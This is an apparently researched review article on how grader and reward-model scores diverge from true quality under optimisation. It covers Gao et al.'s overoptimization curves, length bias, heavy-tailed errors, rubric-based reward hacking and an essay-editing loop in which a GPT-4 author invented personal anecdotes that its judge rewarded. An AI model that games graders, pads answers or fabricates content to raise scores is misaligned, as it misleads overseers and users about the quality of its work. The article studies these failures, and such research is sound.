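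A grader could partly match the experts' ratings just by detecting which critiques are machine-written, without assessing any arguments. For a rough calculation, suppose half of the critiques are machine-written and have an average rating of 0.20, the other half are human-written and average 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 0.33. These averages are invented, but they fit the paper's overall average of a little over 0.3. A grader that gave every machine-written critique one score and every human-written critique a higher one would have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.25/0.33, or about 0.38, with the experts, which is an LMCA score of 38.

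This problem affects the ranking error less, because that measure only compares critiques of the same position. The problem remains, though, because one position can have both a strong critique by a person and several weak ones by models.

Style may also have influenced the experts' ratings. Except in an early period, the rating system hid each critique's source, but the researchers say it was often obvious when a language model had written one. If the experts rated such critiques even slightly lower than they deserved, a grader with the same bias would match their ratings more closely.

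Leaving out the machine-written critiques removes the most obvious clue. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether training Google's Gemma 4 models to avoid risk had affected their judgement of arguments. On 763 human-written critiques, the custom weighted loss before this training was 0.318 for the larger model and 0.355 for the smaller one, and the training made no measurable difference. However, the models could still recognise the team's own long critiques by their style. A stronger check would be to rewrite good and bad critiques in the same plain style, without changing their arguments, and see whether the models still scored as well.

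### Choosing critiques that divide the judges

The team chose some of the machine-written critiques to be difficult. They had language models write many critiques, had their best LLM judges rate them all, and picked from those on which the judges disagreed most. If one judge rates a critique 0.9 and another rates it 0.2, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.35 or more. This method finds mistakes efficiently and saves experts from rating critiques that every judge already rates correctly.

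Some critiques were included because the judge models used in the selection were likely to be wrong about them, so those models' scores probably understate how well they judge ordinary critiques. Newer models that took no part in the selection don't have this disadvantage. This may explain some of the improvement from older models to newer ones, though probably not much, since only some of the critiques were chosen this way.

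Selecting critiques that judges disagree on also misses the mistakes that judges share. If every judge gave 0.9 to a critique as bad as the first one about Aunt Dahlia, the method would not select it. The team partly made up for this by adding some critiques that the best judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. A separate score for these critiques would be useful, because they are closest to what a writer aiming for a high score would produce.

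### Agreement with experts and resistance to optimisation

Most of the critiques in LMCA came from people or models that were trying to refute a position, not to please a particular grader. A high score on the dataset means that a grader's mistakes on such texts are small or rare, but a writer who can make many attempts to please the grader needs to find only one text that it overrates.

Suppose a grader rates bad critiques correctly 99% of the time and gives the other 1% a score of 0.95. Mistakes this rare would hardly lower its LMCA score. But if a program writes 100 bad critiques of a position and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the one it keeps was mistakenly scored 0.95. With 300 critiques, the chance is 95%. A program that learns from the scores could get high scores even more often. If it found that a confident remark about a hidden "ought" scored well,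 it could make the same remark about every moral argument.

To measure how well a model argues, Cooper and colleagues have it write a new critique of a position in the dataset. A second LLM, the judge, then rates the critique using the rubric and existing critiques with their expert ratings. They say these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index. The accuracy they report is for critiques by models that had not been trained against the judge. If a developer trained a model to raise the judge's ratings, those ratings would become a proxy score, and experts would have to rate the new critiques to find out whether the arguments had improved.

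## How quality falls as a reward model's score is pushed up

A developer who trains a language model needs scores for far more texts than people could read. Reward models supply those scores, and pushing the scores up usually improves the texts at first. Since 2020, researchers have measured how long the improvement lasts and what happens when a developer keeps pushing the scores up after it ends.

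### How a reward model learns from preferences

Training begins with pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person has marked the better answer. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, $R(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set out the standard method, which fits these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

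$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-))}\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have the same score, 0.13 if the preferred one is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Pairs that the model scores in the wrong order therefore cause the largest corrections. The loss is computed only on answers in the data, so it doesn't directly limit the scores of answers unlike them.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

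In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same. A loop that rewrites an essay and keeps whichever draft a judge scores higher is a similar search.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the language model's weights. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so PPO maximises the average reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

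KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. For each answer, divide its probability under the new model, $\pi$, by its probability under the original, $\pi_0$, and take the logarithm. KL is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the new model writes:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

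Identical models have a KL of 0. If training removed half of the original model's answers and made the rest twice as likely, KL would be log 2, or 0.69.

Best-of-n sampling also changes which answers come out. The usual formula for its KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 for 100 samples and 8.2 for 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound on the true KL. If a language model gives almost the same answer every time, for example, picking the best of 100 changes very little and the true KL is close to 0.

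### An experiment with a model in place of human raters

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires ratings at many levels of optimisation, which would be expensive to get from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judgement. No human rated the outputs, and the task was following general instructions, not writing essays.

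A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model scored them. The researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. These proxies learned only which answer had won, as they would have from human choices. The researchers then raised each proxy's score, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as they did so.

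The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, which use the square root of KL, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of distance from the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The score is 0 for the original model, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ controls how quickly the improvement turns into decline. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

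The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

#### A worked example

For illustration, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The best-of-n curve then peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$.

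| Samples | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and picking the best of 10,000 is no better than picking the best of nine. Quality declines gradually, but a developer who saw only the proxy score would think the outputs were improving.

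Gao and colleagues fitted the curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning separately, so the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the first cannot be used for the second. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. A given KL therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

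The curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge to the potholes, so the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment cannot detect optimisation that exploits mistakes shared by the proxy and gold models.

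### The size of the proxy and the amount of data

The gold score fell less with larger proxies. As proxy size increased, $\beta$ decreased smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Halving $\beta$ in the worked example would double the peak gold score and move the peak from about 148 samples to about 24 million, more than any developer would draw.

More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

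Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

### Random errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. The noise is error unrelated to the text's quality or to any feature a writer could learn to produce. Noise alone is enough to make the selected texts overrated, even if the judge is right on average.

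Suppose true quality and the grader's errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 100 texts, that text will have an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8. Texts reach the top partly because they are good and partly because the grader happened to overrate them, so choosing by score selects both. The general rule under these assumptions is that true quality makes up a share of the winning score equal to

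$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{var}(\text{error})}.$$

This is what classical test theory calls the reliability of the scores. With 10,000 texts, the winner's score averages about 5.4 and its true quality about 2.7. The gap between the two is wider than with 100 texts, but the winner's true quality is also higher. Normally distributed noise can therefore explain why the proxy score exaggerates progress, but not why the gold score falls.

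### Systematic errors and the taste for length

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In those answers, a shortcut feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality. Best-of-n sampling can exploit this only when the language model happens to write a very long answer, whereas reinforcement learning can train the model to make every answer long. Reinforcement learning can't exploit random errors in the same way, because whatever raised one answer's score by chance won't raise the next one's.

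Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences and grouped the answers from before and after training by length. Any rise in reward within a group had to come from something other than length.

| Preference data | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
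|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices between long answers) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (votes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (machine-made dialogue preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The figure for Stack may be higher because its answers were already near the length limit, which left less to gain from padding.

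Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained with this formula beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only version did slightly better than the standard one. Language models judged these comparisons, and the researchers warn that these models may also favour longer answers.

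Length doesn't fully explain the result, however. The length-only WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens but did better than answers of 141 tokens that the researchers got by picking the longest of eight. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to add description to make its answers longer. The standard PPO answers were almost twice as long as the length-only ones but had about the same win rate, which suggests that much of their extra length was wasted.

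Length bias is hard to remove when the preferences contain little else that a reward model can learn. The WebGPT reward model predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. Balancing the answer lengths in its training data reduced its accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the language model close to texts that the reward model can score properly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it did no more than stopping training early would. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

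Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Formally, as $x$ grows, the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

Suppose the original model writes a worthless text with a reward of 1,000 once in a million answers. Training it to write that text 1% of the time raises the average reward by 10 without making its answers any better. The KL is only about 0.08, less than for picking the better of two samples, because the model behaves as before in the other 99% of cases. With the penalty Singhal and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.04$, this KL would subtract only 0.003 points from the reward.

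Suppose instead that rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A text 10 points above average would then be so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would raise KL by about 0.48 and the average reward by only 0.1. The gain would be about 0.2 points per unit of KL, compared with about 120 in the first example, so the penalty would outweigh it for any $\lambda$ above about 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality to any level.

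Researchers examined two open reward models and found that their rewards appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A language model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

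Heavy tails are therefore a real possibility, but they probably didn't cause the falls seen so far. Kwa and colleagues think Gao's gold scores fell because the proxies' errors depended on quality. This happens, for example, when the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. Putting upper and lower limits on the reward solves the heavy-tail problem but doesn't remove this dependence.

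### Later tests of the curves

The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that quality fell at high KL, often before the first pass through the data was complete. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used Gao's design to test whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

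Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe neatly. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on KL, they derive a gain of roughly

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only with $\sqrt{\log n}$. The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with $\log M$, which adds about 0.7 for each doubling of the data. By this rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

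Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The rule fitted the peak gold scores closely, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible result, not what happens when a developer pushes the proxy's score too far. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model to future work.

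Some developers of reward models report no fall in quality. *APLOT* (2025) describes a reward model whose gold score rose across the whole range of KL tested in a best-of-n experiment, but the score might peak and then fall at higher KL.

#### Rubric-based rewards

Many developers now have an LLM judge check each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use the weighted share of criteria the answer meets as the reward. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have heavy tails. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that models can still exploit it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the same answers against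 the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

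A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge, it favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% if it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or things to avoid, which are harder to list in full than what a good answer should contain.

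The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. But no person made the overall comparisons, and the researchers trained each version only once. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends using models as the reference in such experiments, arguing that a judge that is too generous by a constant amount shifts its whole curve up and cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. This is correct for a constant bias, but the effect of a bias towards longer answers grows as the answers get longer, so a reference judge that shares this bias could hide a real decline.

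#### Human raters

Researchers had already seen the falling curve when people judged quality, which is the best reason to think it is not an artefact of gold models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimising against a reward model first improved summaries and then made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared models trained on human preferences with models trained on simulated ones. In human evaluations, the PPO model trained on human preferences had a win rate of 55%, compared with 44% for the model it started from. The best PPO model trained on the main simulated preferences reached only 43%. Using preferences from a single GPT-4 annotator instead raised this to 50%.

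*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports another, more recent case involving length. One reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length, and by step 60 the language model trained on them was writing answers of the maximum 1,024 tokens. Human raters largely agreed with an LLM judge about the other models in the study, but they scored this one lower because it was too wordy.

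Good accuracy on a fixed test set does not rule out such failures. The reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) predicted 83% of held-out preferences correctly. Yet GPT-4o, standing in for human raters, preferred the PPO-trained model to the original in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and in only 46.8% after 158. The difference is small, but training had brought no benefit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that in creative writing, a task closer to essays, training a grader further for accuracy on fixed comparisons can make it less useful as a reward.

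## An essay-editing loop in which the judge's scores rose and human scores fell

Repeated editing can optimize an essay for a judge's score even when nobody trains a model on that score. One copy of a language model, the judge, scores the essay and suggests changes, a second copy makes them, and the process repeats. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop on college application essays and hired people to score every version. With the weaker of the two models they tested, the judge's scores rose while human scores stalled and then fell.

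*Reward hacking* means raising a grader's score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the text. Pan and colleagues call their result *in-context* reward hacking because the judge's scores and human scores diverged within a conversation, with no change to the model's weights. They count any significant gap between the two as reward hacking, so their use of the term doesn't show that the rewriting exploited an error.

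### How the loop worked

The experiment began with 23 personal essays collected in 2019, before applicants were likely to have used a language model. In separate runs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge used a rubric to score each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (how well the writer develops and reflects on an idea), details (vividness) and style (voice and organisation), and also gave an overall score.

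In each round, the judge wrote comments and scores, and the author used them to rewrite the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions, including the original. Unlike best-of-n sampling, the loop always continued from the newest version, whatever its score, so only the judge's feedback steered the essay towards higher scores.

The researchers also varied how much of the conversation each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. Running every essay through all four gave 92 sequences per model.

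The 23 human raters were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each essay on the same rubric, without seeing the judge's comments or any other version from the same sequence. But each original led to eight sequences across the two models. If the same 23 raters scored them all, the average rater scored about five versions of each original and must have recognised some of the stories. The essays came in random order, so this shouldn't have favoured early versions over late ones.

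### What happened to the scores

In the GPT-3.5 runs, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's average then rose well above the raters' and levelled off, while the raters' average dropped in the last round. Pan and colleagues graph these averages but don't list the values. In the GPT-4 runs, the judge also scored the middle versions higher than the raters did, but the raters' scores then rose too, and the gap was smaller.

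Conventions was the only trait on which human scores for GPT-3.5's essays kept rising with the judge's. On the other traits, human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) similarly reports that language models editing scientific abstracts did well on local edits but struggled with the text as a whole. They improved weak abstracts but made good ones worse. Pan's team had chosen application essays partly because they were better than most student writing in public datasets, so there was less for this kind of editing to fix.

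### Two essays from the experiment

Pan and colleagues print one full sequence for each model. In these runs the judge also scored originality, which the published rubric doesn't include, so the averages below cover five traits.

| Version | GPT-3.5, details | GPT-3.5, average | GPT-4, details | GPT-4, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5.8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Revision 1 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 | 8.0 |
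| Revision 2 | 9 | 8.6 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Revision 3 | 7 | 8.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Revision 4 | 8 | 8.6 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Revision 5 | 7 | 8.0 | 9 | 9.8 |

The GPT-3.5 essay is about a student whose speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. The judge's feedback listed a lack of vivid sensory description as a weakness of the original. The first revision reworded the existing descriptions of wind, rain and muddy water and added almost nothing, yet the new feedback listed vivid sensory descriptions as a strength, and the details score rose from 5 to 8. Later revisions mostly added general remarks about leadership. One of them cut the original's playful last line, about the team finishing in the top three.

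The GPT-4 essay began as general advice about happiness. The judge asked for personal examples, so the author model made up a lonely semester at college and then a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge gave the version with Lisa full marks on every trait, though an applicant who submitted it would be lying to the college. A human rater who saw only one version couldn't know that the stories were invented, so human scores for GPT-4's essays may have risen partly because raters rewarded made-up stories.

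### The same model without the history

To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of such essays, the researchers had it score each version on its own, without the conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ones.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share errors because they are the same model, so the rewriting moves towards text that both wrongly rate as good. They think a shared conversation makes this worse. As the conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles become a smaller part of each copy's input, and both may misread the rubric in the same way.

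The control result is hard to explain by shared errors alone. The separate judge was also GPT-3.5, so it too should have given an inflated score to an essay that exploited a flaw in how the model rates writing. It didn't, so the inflation must have depended on the conversation as well as the essay.

The gap between the GPT-3.5 judge's scores and the human raters' scores also depended on how much of that conversation each role saw. The scores clearly diverged when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, because the gap appeared even when both roles saw only one round, which is less history than in the mismatched case.

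The judge may have been giving higher scores for following its advice. In the GPT-4 sequence, it praised "the addition of a personal anecdote", a comment on what had changed. In the GPT-3.5 sequence, it recommended deeper reflection on the broader implications, then raised the depth score from 7 to 9 and praised the next version for including that reflection. A judge given only the finished essay has no earlier advice to compare it with. This explanation fits the control well but the results with unequal histories less well, because the author always had the judge's latest comments. Researchers could test it by showing the judge the earlier drafts without its earlier comments.

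### Drift, expectation and sample size

The judge might also have become more lenient as the conversation got longer. The control can't rule this out, because the separate judge had no conversation history. The results with unequal histories are evidence against it, because if length alone caused the leniency, a judge that saw three rounds should have been equally lenient whatever the author saw.

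A judge's earlier scores can affect its later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with the note, by up to 0.7 points. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when the note mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 with the full note.

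In Pan's loop, a tendency to score close to earlier scores would have limited the initial rise. Once the scores were high, the same tendency could have kept them high while the essay got worse, which would fit the levelling off in the GPT-3.5 runs. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only earlier scores below 4, so they didn't check whether a high earlier score keeps later scores high.

The same experiment also gives some evidence on whether a judge scores a revision higher because revisions usually improve a text. Calling the creative piece a revision lowered GPT-4.1's score slightly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by having six models score improved answers with and without the history of how they had been improved. With the history, average scores rose for four models and fell for two, all by less than 0.3 points. These results count against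 a general expectation of improvement, but neither study tested whether judges give credit for following their advice, because neither showed the judge its own earlier requests.

In Pan's GPT-3.5 sequence, the second and third revisions are word for word the same, although the instructions called for real edits. The judge's average for the unchanged essay fell from 8.6 to 8.0, and its details score fell from 9 to 7, so the judge didn't automatically raise its scores for every new version. This is only one case, and the model's outputs were partly random, but it also shows how unreliable a single score can be.

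The sample is also small. If a rater's score for an essay is typically off by 1.5 points, then with 23 essays and three raters per essay, the change in the average human score between two rounds has a margin of error of about half a point. Combining all four settings would halve this margin. The gap between the judge's scores and the raters' scores is fairly secure because it lasted for several rounds, but the drop in human scores in the last round is less certain.

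The finding about equal histories is the least secure, because it depends on comparing settings with 23 essays each. A significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the two gaps differ.

### What the experiment leaves open

The same model always played both roles. Without runs in which GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's essays, or the reverse, it is unclear whether sharing a model mattered. This is a serious gap because the shared-errors explanation assumes that it did.

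GPT-4's smaller gap is also only weak evidence that the problem disappears as models improve. The comparison covers two models, both long out of date, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways.

No weights changed, so the author also couldn't learn a trick on one essay and reuse it on the next. The experiment therefore can't show how much training would widen the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models learning to exploit a judge's errors through self-play.

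### Later studies of repeated revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (2024), published at about the same time as Pan's paper, measured how much six models overrated their own outputs and found that the bias grew as the models revised those outputs. Pan and colleagues point out that this study mostly used automatic comparisons with reference texts instead of human ratings.

No published study appears to have repeated Pan's design with current models and human raters. Most later work reports only that scores rise when the judge is part of the loop:

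- In *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, the reviewing model's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over 12 runs. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3.
- In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score rose from 59% to 76%. But three runs of the same writer and grader still differed by 21 percentage points on average, mostly because of a few pairs.
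- In *LLM-REVal* (2025), 35 rejected papers by people gained 0.36 points after revision based on a language model's reviews, and 22 rejected papers by language models gained 0.30.

The *HLER* result looks like Pan's finding on conventions, because the surface of the text improved more than the ideas. But without human scores, we can't confirm that even the gain in clarity was real. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the rise in *LLM-REVal*, since the second round included only papers rejected in the first.

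*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that scores rose from round to round, with instructions that described each story as a revision. After checking some examples by hand, the researchers concluded that a guided rubric had reduced any bias towards the model's own writing. Pan's judge also had a detailed rubric and two scored sample essays, but its scores still diverged from human scores.

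*MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market research reports, tested whether the reviewer gave later versions higher scores just because they came later. A language model compared earlier and later versions without being told which was which, and it consistently preferred the later ones. The first drafts had obvious faults, such as unexplained technical terms and sections that were too short, so the improvement was probably real. A bias towards longer reports could also have contributed to the preference, and hiding the order wouldn't remove that bias.

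Studies using other ways to judge revisions suggest that the benefits come early. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12 rounds of revision on ideas, code and mathematics, and tested whether the code worked. Gains in ideas and code came in the first few rounds. After that, vague requests to improve the answer often brought no further gain or made correct answers wrong, while specific requests still helped. In an example from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept revising its answers with no judge to reject bad changes. The answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Pan's loop also had no step for rejecting worse versions.

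Judge and human scores can be close after revision. In *LLM Review* (2026), language models revised stories using each other's feedback, and a judge's average scores were within 0.02 points of human averages on a scale from 0 to 5. However, the human averages on all five traits were between 3.94 and 4.02, so a judge could closely match them by giving most stories about a 4. More revision also didn't always raise the judge's scores, which fell for concepts and logic after the fourth round.

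*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the clearest later case of exploitation, in which a program repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the program changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock paragraph full of them. The scores rose although the paragraph added no meaning. Unlike the inflated scores in Pan's experiment, this gain came from words in the text, so scoring each explanation without its history would probably not have removed it.

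## Training models to write for a grader

Pan and colleagues' loop did not change the model that rewrote the essays. In 2026, three research groups used a grader's scores to train the writing model itself. The tasks were writing sections of academic papers, arguing moral dilemmas and toning down angry online comments.

### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning needs a single numerical score for each text. A scalar reward model outputs that score directly. A pairwise judge only chooses between two texts, so the training program runs a tournament among the texts and converts their wins into scores. With a rubric, a judge marks each item separately and the program adds up the marks.

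All three groups used forms of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several texts written for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four answers and the grader scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The program subtracts the average, 0.7, then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. A grader's severity has no effect, because marking every answer 0.3 lower leaves these differences the same. Bunched scores are a problem, because the model learns nothing from four answers with the same score.

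In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge scores open-ended writing on each rubric item out of a maximum, and the reward is the total score divided by the sum of the maximums. Scores of 6 out of 10, 3 out of 5 and 4 out of 5 give a reward of 13/20, or 0.65. If the judge returns no valid scores, the text gets a default reward of 0.4. This default is harmless when failures are rare and random, but a text that caused the judge's output to fail would earn more than a text scored at 0.3.

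Adding up the marks hides which items a text failed, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out. On a ten-point rubric, an introduction that misstates the paper's main result and one that only lacks an outline both get 0.8 if each fault costs two points. Yazdani's team instead uses a model from test theory. In its standard form, a text of quality $\theta$ passes item $k$ with probability

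$$P_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(\theta-b_k)}},$$

where $b_k$ is the difficulty of the item and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates good texts from weak ones. The program estimates $\theta$ from the whole pattern of passes and failures. In this model, the estimate depends only on the sum of $a_k$ over the items passed, so the method in effect replaces hand-assigned points with weights fitted to data. On medical, scientific and other tasks, a small model trained this way averaged 1.7 points more on the rubric criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the fitted weights treat a false claim as serious only if texts that contain one also tend to fail other items.

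Rubric rewards don't always lead to padding. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained to follow complex instructions raised its average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers measured it on the same examples they had used to pick the best version of the model.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, found that rubrics were more accurate when written with the help of reference answers. For prose, the natural reference is a text by an expert.

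### Rubrics tuned on expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave language models real academic papers with either the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion removed, and had them write the missing section at about its original length. Without a length limit, models wrote up to three times as much as the experts, which tended to raise their scores.

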